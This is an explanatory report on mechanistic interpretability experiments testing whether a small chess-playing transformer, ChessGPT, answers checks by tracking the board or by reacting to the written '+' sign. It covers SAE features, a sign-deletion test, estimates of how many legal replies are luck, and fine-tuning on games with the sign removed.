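# Token-triggered circuits and board representation in transformers

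## Reacting to a symbol versus tracking the board

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, learns to produce legal moves when trained only on written records of games, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. It can obey a rule of the game in two ways. It may compute the current position from the moves so far and derive what that position allows, using a *board representation*, which is internal activity that encodes the position and that the model uses to choose its output. Or it may use a *token-triggered circuit*, a set of model components that produces a fixed effect on the output whenever a particular token (one unit of text) appears, whatever the position. Such a circuit can make the model follow the rule if the token happens to mark the situation where the rule applies.

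A model that reacts to a symbol can behave just like one that tracks the board. Written chess records put a "+" after every move that gives check, meaning a move that leaves the enemy king under attack, and the player in check must deal with the attack at once. A small chess model known as ChessGPT replies legally to about 99% of checks. It could be using the position, since the moves in the record fix where every piece stands, or it could be using the "+", which sits a few characters before the reply. The sign and the check always occur together in ordinary game records, so those records can't show which explanation is right. When the sign is deleted, ChessGPT's legal replies fall below 60%. *Checking out models*, Yusuf's write-up of a group project at a research bootcamp in Oxford, concludes that training "hardcoded a circuit" that detects the "+" and restricts the model's moves. The group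 inferred this circuit from the model's behaviour but did not find it inside the network, and Yusuf named the search for it as the natural next step.

### How a transformer chooses the next character

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token. It computes a raw score for each candidate, called a *logit*, and then converts the scores into probabilities. During training, an algorithm runs the model over real text and adjusts its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The penalty for each token, the *loss*, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it.

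Every token position has a vector called the *residual stream*. It starts as an encoding of the token at that position, and each layer then adds to it in turn. A layer consists of *attention heads* and an *MLP* (multilayer perceptron). The heads carry information between positions. Each head gives every earlier position a weight and adds a weighted mix of their contents to the current one. The MLP works on a single position and consists of neurons, each of which becomes active when the stream matches some pattern and then pushes the stream in a fixed direction. After the last layer, the model computes the logits from the stream at the final position. A head can use only what lower layers have already written, so a token's identity is available from the first layer, but anything the network has to compute is available only above the layers that compute it.

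Researchers use several tools to study a model's internals. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a fact, such as the content of a square, from the model's activations. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) approximates an activation vector x as a weighted sum of directions plus a bias, x ≈ Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ + b, with few of the weights fᵢ above zero at once. Each direction dᵢ is an *SAE feature*. *Ablation* means removing or neutralising a component to find out which behaviour depends on it. In *activation patching*, researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another to see which ones account for a difference in behaviour. Some researchers use this term more loosely, for setting features to values they choose.

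SAE features hint that both kinds of mechanism may coexist. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained hundreds of SAEs on chess and Othello models. Many of the features marked only surface properties of the text, such as the presence of certain tokens, while others marked a knight on a given square or a pinned piece.

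### The check sign in written chess

Chess programs store games in Portable Game Notation (PGN), a plain text format. Here is the start of a game as ChessGPT would receive it:

`;1.e4 e5 2.f4 Qh4+ 3.`

Each game in ChessGPT's training text begins with a semicolon. In one game, both sides advance the pawn in front of the king, White advances the neighbouring pawn to f4, and Black's queen goes to h4, where it attacks the white king on e1 along the diagonal that White's last move opened. The text "3." then marks the start of White's third move. White has 29 *pseudo-legal* moves, which follow the rules for how each piece moves but may leave the player's own king under attack. Only two are legal: the pawn move g3, which blocks the diagonal, and the king move Ke2. The next character therefore has to be "g" or "K". An "N", as in the common developing move Nf3, would begin an illegal move.

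The "+" in this fragment is redundant, because replaying the moves without it still shows the queen attacking the king. The format's specification, *PGN-Standard*, requires the sign after every checking move but forbids using its presence or absence to tell two possible moves apart. It also suggests that programs reading imperfect files should insert missing check signs, which they could not do if the sign carried information that the moves did not. FIDE's *Appendix C. Algebraic Notation*, the world chess federation's rules for writing moves, also uses "+" for check. Checkmate is marked with "#", but no reply follows it because the game is over.

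The "+" sign is both redundant and incomplete. It shows that there is a check but not which piece is attacking or from where, and PGN doesn't mark double or discovered checks differently. In the fragment, g3 is a legal reply to Qh4+, but it wouldn't block some other checks. A model that answers 99% of checks legally must therefore get these details from the moves, even if it gets the fact of being in check from the sign. The open question about ChessGPT is how it detects that the king is under attack, not whether it uses the board at all.

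### ChessGPT

Chess suits this kind of question because its rules are deterministic, so a researcher can compute the true position after any sequence of moves, even one nobody has played, and compare the model's output with it. Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues made this case in an early paper, *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021).

The model comes from Karvonen's *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024). It has 8 layers with 8 attention heads each, a 512-dimensional residual stream and 25 million parameters, far fewer than commercial language models. Karvonen trained it from random weights on 16 million human games from the website Lichess, about 6.5 billion characters. Each token is one of 32 characters, so "Qh4+" takes up four positions, including one for the "+". The model's input is limited to 1,023 characters,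 or roughly 92 turns of a game.

The model's moves are legal 99.6% of the time. Memorisation cannot explain this, because Karvonen found that by the tenth turn, none of the 100 games he sampled from the model still matched a game in the training data. He also found that probes could recover the content of nearly every square from the model's activations.

The 8-layer model's usual rating of about 1300 on the Elo chess scale is an estimate based on its 46% score against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, which Karvonen put at around 1300. Karvonen's earlier blog post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), gave the same rating to a model with 50 million parameters, and later write-ups sometimes confuse the two models. In the paper, the 50-million-parameter model has 16 layers and scored 64% in the same test.

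In this report, "ChessGPT" always means Karvonen's 8-layer model. *ChessGPT* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses the same name for a different system, an existing language model with 3 billion parameters that was fine-tuned on game records and on chess books, blogs and forum posts. Its training data included a great deal of English prose about chess, including about check. None of the results on the check sign concern that model.

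### Three hypotheses about the reply to check

There are three ways in which ChessGPT could arrive at the fact that it must answer a check.

- Sign only: the "+" is the model's sole source for that fact when it chooses a reply. The board still supplies the details, such as which square to block.
- Position only: the model works out from the moves that the king is under attack, and the "+" has no influence on the reply.
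- Both: the network contains a response to the sign and a computation from the position, and in ordinary games one of them normally prevails.

All three give the same output on normal records. Their outputs differ when an experimenter edits the text so that the sign and the position disagree, either by adding a sign the position doesn't warrant or by removing one it does.

| | Check on the board, "+" deleted | No check on the board, "+" added |
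|---|---|---|
| Sign only | Moves as if there were no check; legal only by luck | Shift towards king moves and other answers to a check |
| Position only | No change | No change |
| Both | Anything from a small loss to a large one | Anything from a small shift to a large one |

A player who overlooks a check will sometimes answer it by luck, for instance by moving the king for some other reason. In the fragment above, a random choice among White's 29 pseudo-legal moves would be legal about 7% of the time. ChessGPT does not choose at random, so its rate of lucky answers depends on the test positions and on which moves it tends to play. The sign-only hypothesis therefore predicts that the legal-move rate will drop to some baseline above zero, and the rate is little evidence for or against the hypothesis until someone measures that baseline.

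Deleting the "+" also makes the result harder to interpret, because it gives the model false evidence that there is no check. Every check in ChessGPT's training games was marked with a "+", so a missing "+" always meant no check. The model has to combine this false evidence with whatever it has computed from the moves, and it could play an illegal move because the two conflict, even if it tracks the position quite well. A large fall in legal replies is therefore strong evidence against the hypothesis that the model uses only the position, but weaker evidence that it uses only the sign rather than both.

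The combined hypothesis fits almost any result of such edits, so it is hard to refute from behaviour alone. Testing it requires interventions inside the network. If someone ablates the components that respond to "+" and the model still gives legal replies on normal text, it has a second route to them. If its replies become no better than those of a player who ignores checks, the model was relying entirely on the "+".

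### Why training may favour a redundant symbol

According to Yusuf, a network would depend on "+", a character that adds nothing to the moves, because of correlation. In millions of examples, "+" came just before a restricted set of moves, so the model could learn the restriction from the character without computing any attack. Some made-up numbers show how strong the incentive is. Suppose White moves the king in a tenth of all moves but in half of all replies to check. A model with no rule for "+" gives "K" a probability of 0.1 everywhere. On replies to check, its average loss for predicting whether the king moves is then about 1.20 (using natural logarithms). If it raises the probability to 0.5 after every "+", the loss falls to 0.69. This reduction requires only a single association between two characters, which the model can learn early in training, before it has a usable board.

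The sign is also only three characters before the full stop at which the model chooses White's move in the fragment, and one attention head in the first layer could fetch it. By contrast, Karvonen's probes read the board most accurately after layer 6 of 8, so if the model computed check from that board, only the last layers could use the result.

Once a model responds reliably to the "+" that marks check, it gains little from also detecting check from the pieces. If every check in the training data carries a "+", the two signals always agree, so the second would not make the reply easier to predict. Training therefore puts almost no pressure on the model to connect a piece-based detector to its reply.

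Researchers discuss this pattern as *shortcut learning* and *simplicity bias*. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) describes shortcut learning as using features that predict the target in the training data without reflecting its deeper structure, as when image classifiers rely on texture or background. Simplicity bias means that standard training methods favour simpler solutions among those that fit the data. Freeborn traces the idea to Arpit et al. (2017) and Valle-Pérez et al. (2018), and treats it as a hypothesis about why large networks generalise as well as they do. He also describes a 2018 demonstration in which Gary Marcus trained a small network to return whatever number it received, but gave it only even numbers. The network worked on other even numbers nearby but produced nonsense for odd ones, because the training data fit both the rule Marcus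 intended and the rule the network learned.

The check sign, "+", only partly fits the literature on shortcuts. A classifier that relies on a grassy background to identify cows makes mistakes on ordinary photographs, because grass is a poor guide to whether a cow is present. The "+" is never wrong in a correctly written game, so relying on it becomes a fault only when the notation is incorrect. Freeborn characterises shortcuts as compressing noise instead of signal, which is hard to say of a character that by definition means the king is in check.

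The simplicity argument is also weakened a good deal by the fact that ChessGPT has to predict the "+" as well as read it. After "Qh4" the next character is either "+" or a space, and only the position determines which. Training therefore rewards computing check from the board at that point in the text. *Interpretability of SAE Features Representing Check in ChessGPT*, a five-day student project by Kutasov and Steinberg, found that the model writes the sign in about 97% of the places where one belongs. So the network already devotes most of the capacity that a check detector needs. It may still lack a way to use the detector's result when predicting the reply a few characters later. In normal text it hardly needs one, because the written "+" already provides that information.

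This makes the combined hypothesis more plausible than it first looks. It also means that reading the "+", though simpler than computing an attack from scratch, is perhaps not much simpler than reusing a result the network computed one token earlier.

### What causes the output, and what counts as understanding

Writers on these experiments readily describe models as knowing or understanding things. Yusuf says that without the sign the model "genuinely does not know it is in check", and describes the retrained version as having something closer to genuine board understanding. Such phrases conflate a claim that experiments can test with one that depends on how we define knowing and understanding.

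Two causal interventions can test whether a model reacts to a symbol or tracks the board. One changes the symbol while keeping the position fixed, and the other changes the model's internal encoding of the position while keeping the text fixed. In each case, researchers can measure whether the reply changes, using logits or the percentage of legal moves. People who disagree about whether any machine understands anything can still agree on these results.

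Assessing the other claim first requires a definition of understanding. Freeborn, a philosopher, offers one designed to apply to machines as well as people. On his definition, a system systematically understands a property of some target to the extent that it meets four conditions. First, it contains a part that serves as an adequate model of some aspect of the target. Second, that internal model tracks the property without having memorised it. Third, stable principles, which he calls bridge principles, connect the terms of the model to those of the target. Fourth, the system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees and does not require consciousness or the ability to explain oneself.

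Suppose the target is a chess game and the property is whether the king is in check. A model that responds only to "+" tracks this property faithfully in every well-formed record, but it does not meet the last condition because it derives nothing from a representation of the pieces. How much that matters depends on which changes the tracking is expected to survive. Freeborn wants it to hold across what he calls the relevant perturbation family, but his definition does not settle whether a chess record with a missing check sign belongs to that family. Someone who cares about chess will probably include it because the game on the board is the same, while someone who regards the model as a predictor of PGN text can reasonably leave it out because a record without the sign is not correct PGN.

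Under the definition, a single model can also qualify in one task and fail in another. ChessGPT may well work out from the position that a move gives check when it has to write the "+", but rely on the written "+" when it has to reply. Freeborn expects deep learning systems to be like this quite often, competent in locally reliable fragments that share no common principle. He calls this the Fractured Understanding Hypothesis.

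## Deleting the check sign from ChessGPT's input

Jon Kutasov and David Steinberg found the first evidence that ChessGPT depends on the "+" while studying whether SAE features that score well as detectors of check actually serve that function when the model chooses a move. The work was their five-day final project for ARENA, an AI safety training programme, and they warn that their code may contain bugs. They first worked out what the features respond to, then forced them on and watched the model's output. Finally, they deleted the "+" to test whether the model could handle a typo.

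### Thirty features that mark check

The features come from the SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained on the residual stream after layer 6 of 8. The SAE used in this project has 4,096 features, eight for each of the stream's 512 dimensions, and about 3,900 of them are in use. To score a feature, Karvonen and colleagues counted it as on whenever its activation passed some fraction of its maximum, then compared when it was on with a fact that a chess program can compute from the position. They did this only at the full stop before White's move, where no move is half written.

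A linear probe and the best single feature both scored 1.00 for check on the F1 scale, where 1 means no false alarms and no missed cases. Scores were much lower for pins (a piece cannot move without exposing the king behind it) and forks (one piece attacks two others), although these are also facts about which piece attacks what. The probe scored 0.67 for pins and 0.68 for forks, and the best features scored 0.33 and 0.38. In hindsight, the gap hints that the model had an easier source for check, because PGN has a mark for check but none for pins or forks. The model may also store pins and forks in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

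Kutasov and Steinberg studied 30 features that scored as perfect classifiers on these metrics for whether the player to move is in check. "Perfect" here mainly means that the features give no false alarms. The researchers say in a reply to a comment on their post that many of the features activate only when there is a check, but miss many checks.

To find out which checks a feature covers, they collected the positions where it was most active and computed simple descriptions of each: where the king stood, which piece attacked it and from what direction. They kept any description that fitted most of the positions. Feature 3911 marks attacks by a knight. Features 614 and 2381 mark a rook or queen attacking from above the king, 3168 a rook or queen attacking from the side, and 2794 a bishop or queen on the diagonal from the top left. Almost all of these features also activated in a few positions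 that did not fit their descriptions, and many other features had no simple description.

The sign cannot supply such distinctions, since it is the same character for every check. The direction of an attack depends on where the king stands relative to the attacker, so a feature that marks direction has to draw on the position. The knight feature is weaker evidence that features draw on the position, because it could combine the letter "N" and the sign without representing the board. After "Nd4+", both characters are in the text a few characters back, and apart from discovered checks, the two together almost always mean that a knight is attacking.

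The two also looked at where in the text features are active. They ran 100 games through the model and sorted the characters into seven groups by their place in the PGN pattern, such as full stops, piece letters and capture signs. Almost half of the SAE's features belonged to a single group. They concluded that many of the 30 check features do not affect the prediction at the full stop, even though their scores come from there. This could happen if a feature is weakly active at the full stop, enough to pass the low thresholds that usually gave the best scores, but strongly active elsewhere.

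### Forcing the features on

A feature that coincides with check may still have no influence on the move. To test for influence, Kutasov and Steinberg changed the features and left the text alone. They encoded the residual stream into SAE features, set all 30 to 0.3 times their highest activation, decoded the result and corrected for the SAE's reconstruction error. With the correction, everything cancels except the intended change:

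x′ = x + Σ (0.3mᵢ − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

Here x is the original stream, mᵢ is the highest activation of feature i, and the sum runs over the 30 features.

They then measured the logit for "K", reasoning that a player in check moves the king much more often than one who is not. In positions without a check, the logit rose from about zero to become by far the highest of any character's. In positions with a check, it was already fairly high and rose further. They also report that turning the features down lowers it considerably.

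So at least some of the 30 features influence the reply. The intervention is crude, though, because it turns on the features for a knight's attack, a rook's attack from the side and a bishop's attack from the corner at once, a combination that no legal position contains. It also raised the logits of characters that cannot follow a full stop, probably because some of the features belong to other points in the PGN pattern. One feature raised "R" along with "K". A higher logit for "K" shows a preference for king moves, but those moves may not be legal. In the fragment from the previous section, where Black's queen gives check from h4, the white king can move to e2 but not to f2.

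### The deletion test

The last experiment used positions in which White is in check, with the "+" removed from Black's last move, so a text ending in "Nd4+ 26." became "Nd4 26." The moves and the position stayed the same, and the model still had to continue after the full stop.

Without the check sign, the 30 features almost never activated, and the probability that ChessGPT gave a legal move fell from about 100% to about 60%. Kutasov and Steinberg read these figures off a plot and do not say how many positions they tested. Yusuf reports that a later group measured 57.6% on the same model, so a bug or an odd sample is unlikely to explain the drop.

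The result for the features shows that a feature can classify a fact about the board without error and still depend on the notation. Karvonen and colleagues computed the features' perfect scores on ordinary game records, where "+" follows every check and nothing else. On such records, a feature that responds to "+" gets the same score as one that responds to an attacked king, however many games the test includes.

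Karvonen and his co-authors took precautions because the text could inflate their scores. They left out pieces still on their starting squares, which a network can predict from how far the game has progressed. Including these pieces raised the board score of an SAE trained after the first layer, where there is very little board information, from 0.01 to 0.52. They also trained probes on a copy of the network with random weights, where the probe for castling rights scored 0.89. They attribute such high scores to move number and to patterns in the text, such as the "0-0" that records castling.

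The probe for check scored 0.00 on the random copy, but this is not good evidence that the trained model's perfect score reflects the board. A trained network can learn an attention head that picks out the "+" and carries it to the full stop. An untrained network has no such head, which would be enough to explain the zero. The random copy reveals only text patterns that leak through any network, so it cannot rule out patterns that a network has to learn to use.

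The deletion shows that the 30 features depend on the sign, but not that they detect only the sign. They may activate only when the sign is present and the network has also computed an attack from the moves. The features for particular directions of attack suggest something like this. The stream may also still contain information about the check when the features are inactive. When Karvonen and his co-authors reconstructed the whole board from activations, their best SAE scored 0.85 and linear probes 0.98, so an SAE leaves out some of what the stream contains. A probe trained to detect check from the activations on the edited text would have been a more direct test, but Kutasov and Steinberg don't report one.

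### The model detects check before the sign appears

Before deleting any signs, Kutasov and Steinberg made sure that the model could detect a check. They cut off game records just before a "+" and had the model predict the next character. It predicted "+" in about 97% of cases.

At that point the network can infer the "+" only from the moves. A hit rate of 97% over ordinary games would be hard to reach by guessing from each move alone, since the same queen move gives check in one position and not in another. Some checks are easy to guess this way, such as an early bishop capture on f7, the square next to Black's uncastled king.

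The test included only places where a sign belongs, so a model that wrote "+" after every move would have scored 100%, and the results don't show how often ChessGPT writes a sign where none belongs. That rate is probably low, because training penalises frequent errors. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, found the side to move in check on about 7% of boards in games from Lichess, which also supplied ChessGPT's training data. If ChessGPT put a "+" after even 5% of the moves that do not give check, about two in five of its signs would be wrong.

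This result rules out the simple explanation that ChessGPT never learned to detect attacks on the king because the written sign made it unnecessary. It also counts against the sign-only hypothesis. The activations at each character depend only on that character and the ones before it, so at the "4" they are the same in "Qh4+ 3." and "Qh4 3.". Deleting the sign therefore leaves intact whatever the network computed at the "4" to predict the sign, and an attention head at the full stop can read from the "4" as well as from the "+". For the sign-only hypothesis to hold, the network must compute at the "4" that the king is in check but never use that information at the full stop, which is three characters later when the sign is deleted.

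That is possible if the network finishes detecting the check only in its last layers, because few or no layers then remain to move the result to the full stop. Karvonen's probes read the board most accurately after layer 6, so late detection is plausible. Kutasov and Steinberg did not measure the layer at which the network finishes detecting the check, which would be part of locating the responsible components. The 97% therefore makes the sign-only hypothesis less likely but does not refute it.

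If the network used its own check detection in every reply, it would answer close to 97% of unmarked checks legally, but it answers only about 60% legally. In many positions, either the result of that detection does not reach the reply or something overrides it.

### How many of the legal replies are luck

Kutasov and Steinberg were surprised that the figure was as high as 60%. They reasoned that a model choosing at random among the moves that would be legal without the check should do worse, so ChessGPT must retain some information about the check even with the 30 features inactive. Estimating how much it retains requires knowing how often a player who ignores a check would make a legal move by chance.

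Let b be that accidental rate, and let p be the share of replies that take account of the check, all of which are assumed to be legal. The remaining replies are legal at the rate b. Then

0.60 = p + (1 − p)b, which gives p = (0.60 − b) / (1 − b).

After 1.e4 e5 2.f4 Qh4+, 2 of White's 29 pseudo-legal moves are legal, so a uniform random choice among them is legal with probability b = 0.07. The estimated share of ChessGPT's replies that take account of the check, even though the text no longer marks it, is then p ≈ 0.57. If b were 0.20, p would be 0.50.

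This opening illustrates the calculation but does not test the model. It is common enough that ChessGPT may answer it from memory, and the model plays nothing like a player who chooses moves uniformly at random. A realistic player who overlooked the queen's check would probably play Nf3, which attacks the queen but is illegal. In positions where White can take the checking piece, a player may answer the check by luck, taking the piece just to win it without noticing the check.

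Nobody has measured b for ChessGPT. The closest work is by Marosi and Antal, whose chess models treat each move as one token and therefore have no separate "+". They removed the replies to check from the training loss of some models, so those models still received the replies as input but never learned to predict them. They trained others only on games in which no check occurs. At the first check of each of 1,704 new games, these models assigned legal replies a total probability of between 0.43 and 0.52, compared with 0.85 to 0.91 for models with ordinary training.

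| Assumed b | Where the value comes from | Implied p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | Uniform choice in the example position | 0.57 |
| 0.20 | Arbitrary, for comparison | 0.50 |
| 0.43 | Lowest value for models never trained to answer check (Marosi and Antal) | 0.30 |
| 0.52 | Highest value for such models (Marosi and Antal) | 0.17 |

If either of the last two values is correct, luck would account for half or more of ChessGPT's legal replies to unmarked checks, and those replies would be considerably weaker evidence that the model retains much information about the check.

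Those values are probably too high for a player who cannot detect check. Marosi and Antal compared pairs of positions using the same two quiet moves, one legal only on the first board and the other only on the second. Models trained on games without a check preferred the legal move on both boards in 65% to 78% of pairs, depending on model size. A model that ranked moves without using the board would score zero. The trained models seem to have learned some king safety from positions outside check, where a move can also expose the king. When Marosi and Antal also removed the training signal from positions of that kind, their estimate of what the rest of the data contributed fell by 63%, compared with 33% or 19% when they removed random positions.

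ChessGPT has presumably learned the same habit from the same kind of position, and the habit doesn't depend on the check sign. Whether a legal reply produced by this habit counts as luck or as taking account of the check is partly a matter of definition. Someone testing the sign-only hypothesis should count it as part of b, because a model that could detect check only from the sign would still have the habit after the sign was deleted.

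The accidental rate also varies with the kind of check. One of the models trained on games without a check put 0.57 of its probability on legal replies when a knight gave check, but 0.39 when the only legal replies were to block. The mix of checks in a test set could shift b by much of the range in the table. Marosi and Antal also measured probability spread over all moves, in games between players rated at least 1,500, so their figures do not carry over directly. Training a character-level model on PGN, with replies to check excluded from the loss, would give a closer estimate.

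Marosi and Antal's experiments also suggest what the check sign might contribute. A 64-million-parameter model with no training on replies to check put 0.48 of its probability on moves that ignored the check but would otherwise have been legal. Yet when there were two or more legal replies, the one it ranked highest was the move actually played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for the model with ordinary training. Marosi and Antal then restored the training on replies to check. Within eight training steps, the probability of moves that ignore the check fell to 0.14 and that of legal king moves rose from 0.20 to 0.47, while the ranking among the legal replies hardly changed.

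The model seems to have already been able to distinguish good replies from bad ones, but it lacked the shift away from ordinary moves. In ChessGPT, the "+" may trigger that shift. Deleting it would then return ChessGPT to ordinary play, which is fairly often legal by accident and through general king safety. This would fit the effect of the 30 features on the logit for "K". However, this explanation relies on an analogy between different models, and the shift may involve more than one mechanism. When Marosi and Antal taught a smaller model to answer knight checks, its replies to checks it had to block did not improve.

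### A missing sign is also a cue

In ChessGPT's training games, a move written without a "+" never gave check. Deleting the "+" from a checking move therefore removes a correct cue and also falsely indicates that the move doesn't give check. No estimate of b can correct this flaw in the deletion test.

Bayes' rule shows how much the false cue could matter. Let c be the probability of check that a model would assign from the moves alone, and let ε be the share of checks in its training text that lack a sign. Once the model has read a space in the place where the sign would have stood, the probability of check becomes

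cε / (cε + 1 − c).

Suppose the model is 95% sure from the moves that there is a check, and one check in a thousand lacks its sign. If the sign is missing, the probability of check falls to about 2%. Even if the model was 99.9% sure, the probability would fall to 50%. Practically no checks in ChessGPT's training data lacked the sign, which makes the fall steeper. A network need not follow Bayes' rule on a kind of text that was absent from its training data. But training rewards it for weighing evidence this way on the training text, where a space right after a move is extremely reliable evidence that there is no check.

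A model with a full board representation could therefore also fail the test, because the space could outweigh an attack that the model has computed correctly. The 97% result makes this a real possibility for ChessGPT, because in nearly all of these positions the network has just predicted a "+" and the next character contradicts it. The inactive features are as consistent with this explanation as with a plain detector of the sign, since the space could be keeping them off.

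The drop to 60% rules out the position-only hypothesis and shows that ChessGPT gives the notation a lot of weight compared with its own computation from the moves, though that computation need not be missing or poor.

Notation that never marks check avoids the problem, because a missing sign then carries no information. Marosi and Antal trained their models on such notation. After ordinary training, the model closest to ChessGPT in size, with 24 million parameters, put 0.89 of its probability on legal replies to check, so a network of this size can learn to answer most checks from the moves alone. ChessGPT's dependence on the sign seems to come from the notation it learned from rather than from a limit on what such a network can compute.

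### Replications

The later measurement of 57.6% appears to be the only replication, and it used the same model. Nobody seems to have published a deletion test on any general-purpose language model, including those from 2025 and 2026.

Recent work on chess and language models tends to use move notation that has no check sign to delete. *ChessQA* (2025), a benchmark of how well language models understand chess, writes moves in UCI, which gives only the start and end squares, so the queen's move to h4 is written "d8h4". One stated reason is to avoid the suffixes for check and mate. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) uses the same notation to study generative chess models.

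*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* (2026) provides a slightly more relevant comparison. Language models made fewer illegal moves with PGN-style notation than with UCI, which the paper suggests is probably because chess writing in their training data uses PGN-style notation more often. PGN marks checks and UCI does not, so the check sign could account for part of the difference. But the two notations also differ in how they write moves that don't give check, so the comparison cannot isolate the sign's effect.

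Deleting the "+" might well hurt a general-purpose model less than it hurt ChessGPT. People often leave the sign out when they type chess moves into forum posts, so web training data probably includes many unmarked checks. For a model trained on that data, a missing sign would be weaker evidence that there is no check, so deleting it would still remove a cue but would mislead the model less.

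## Retraining ChessGPT on games without the check sign

If ChessGPT answers unmarked checks badly because its training text marked every check, then training it on text that marks none might cure the problem. Four participants in ARBOx3 tried this. ARBOx is a two-week bootcamp in Oxford, as its organisers describe it in OAISI's *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026). The team deleted every "+" from a set of game records and continued training the model on 10,000 of them, one game for every 1,600 in the original training data. Researchers call such further training of an existing model *fine-tuning*. The team then tested both versions of the model on positions where the player to move is in check, with the sign in the text and without it. Yusuf reports these results:

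| | Original model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Legal replies, "+" present | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| Legal replies, "+" deleted | 57.6% | 92.2% |
| Gap between the two | 41.7 points | 5.7 points |
| Same move with and without "+" | 43.2% | 63.0% |

After fine-tuning, illegal replies to unmarked checks fell from 42.4% to 7.8%, while illegal replies to marked checks rose from 0.7% to 2.1%. The post doesn't give the number of test positions, so the rise could be noise, though the fall is almost certainly too large to be. Marosi and Antal trained a model of similar size without check signs, and it put 0.89 of its probability on legal replies. The fine-tuned model does about as well on unmarked checks, although the two measures differ.

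The rise to 63.0% in the last row is weaker evidence than it looks for Yusuf's claim that the model's predictions have become more stable. The model can only play the same move in both versions of a position if both replies are legal or both are illegal, so agreement tends to rise whenever legality does. Before fine-tuning, at most 0.7% of positions could have the same illegal reply twice, so the model gave the same legal reply in 42.5% to 43.2% of positions. That is about three quarters of the 57.6% where its reply without the sign was legal. The same calculation gives about two thirds for the fine-tuned model, so when it answers an unmarked check legally, it is no more likely than the original to play the move it would have played with the sign. The positions it newly gets right may be ones with several reasonable replies, which would lower the figure. Still, the sign seems to affect its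 choice of move quite often.

### A new pathway or a corrected assumption

Yusuf thinks the model had to build a new pathway that works out from the pieces whether the king is in check. The results in the table fit a smaller change equally well. In ChessGPT's original training text, a missing check sign always meant there was no check. Fine-tuning may have taught the model to stop relying on that rule, which would let it use a computation it already had.

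In the formula from the previous section, ε is the share of checks that are unmarked. No check has a sign in the stripped games, so ε is 1, and the probability of check after a missing sign equals c, the probability that the model assigns from the moves alone. For the model in the earlier example, which is 95% sure from the moves, this probability rises from about 2% to 95%. The model's ability to detect attacks, which determines c, does not have to change.

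The 10,000 games contain plenty of examples for learning this. ChessGPT's training games average about 400 characters, or roughly 37 turns. If the side to move is in check on about 7% of boards, as in the Lichess games that Marosi and Antal examined, each game contains about five checks, and the fine-tuning data contain around 50,000. At nearly all of these checks, the original model predicts a "+", but the text has a space, followed by a reply that makes sense only if the king is under attack. The space and the reply both produce large training losses, which push the model away from treating a space as a sign that there is no check.

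The original training data contained perhaps 80 million checks by the same estimate. That ratio makes it less likely that the model built an entire attack detector during fine-tuning, but does not rule it out, because a model that already tracks the pieces has most of what such a detector needs. In Marosi and Antal's experiments, the model largely stopped ignoring checks within eight training steps, which suggests that a response to check can form quickly once the model has what it needs.

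An intermediate possibility is that ChessGPT could already detect the check at the last character of the checking move, where it predicts the "+", but had no connection from that result to the reply. Fine-tuning would then have added the connection. Yusuf's word "pathway" could describe this case, but the claim that the model learned to compute checks would be wrong.

### Mistaking checkmate for check

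The team's test on checkmate helps to choose between these explanations. They took 1,000 positions in which the last move gives mate and had the model predict the next character, which should be "#". The model was right 79.6% of the time with the earlier check signs left in the record and 72.9% of the time with them removed. Of the wrong predictions, 99.5% were "+". They apparently tested the original model, because Yusuf lists the same test on the fine-tuned model as future work.

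When the model writes "+" in place of "#", it has correctly marked the attack on the king and made a mistake only about the escape squares. Yusuf does not say whether the breakdown of errors covers both runs. If it holds for the run with no signs in the record, the model detected an attack on the king in about 99.9% of these positions. Together with Kutasov and Steinberg's finding that ChessGPT writes 97% of check signs correctly, this is good evidence that the model could detect attacks from the moves before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning did not have to create that ability, so Yusuf's data are evidence against the strongest version of Yusuf's interpretation.

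Mating moves may be easier to recognise than the average check because they are often obvious, such as a protected queen landing next to the king. Every position in the test called for a sign, so the test could not detect false alarms. The model also made these predictions at the end of the checking move, so they don't show that the result was available at the full stop, where the model chooses its reply. They therefore don't rule out the intermediate explanation.

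Yusuf concludes from the errors that the model has partly learned to detect an attack but struggles with the harder computation for checkmate. This is plausible, since mate depends on every possible escape, block and capture. But the base rates would also produce this kind of error. A game contains several checks on average and at most one mate, so a model that can't distinguish the two will be right more often if it writes "+".

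The model was 6.7 points worse at recognising mate in the run with earlier check signs removed, although those signs do not affect whether the final position is mate. ChessGPT therefore seems to perform slightly worse on text without check signs, even where no particular sign matters. If the team deleted every "+" in the record when they measured the 57.6%, rather than just the last one, some of that drop may reflect the same general impairment.

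### Runs that broke the model

The team also fine-tuned a model on games with "+" inserted at random points where there was no check. Its rate of legal moves in normal positions dropped to 50% or 51%, whether the training games kept or lost their real check signs, and whether or not the test text contained false ones. Yusuf reads this as confirmation that the model relies on "+" so heavily that corrupted signs break everything.

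That conclusion does not follow. The moves in the corrupted games still determine the position, so a model can reduce its loss by learning to ignore the unreliable sign. If the damage came from reacting to false signs, it should also have lessened on test text without them, but it did not. The problem seems more general. The learning rate may have been too high, or the insertions may have fallen inside moves and taught the model malformed notation.

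The experiments on "x", the capture sign, have a similar problem. The original model made legal moves 99.1% of the time with the sign in the text and 89.6% without it. Like "+", the "x" is redundant, because a piece that arrives on an occupied square must be capturing. The 9.5-point drop suggests that ChessGPT also relies on it. The drop doesn't show that the model depends on "x" about a quarter as much as on "+", because the check test used only positions where the deleted sign mattered, and nothing in the post suggests that the capture test did.

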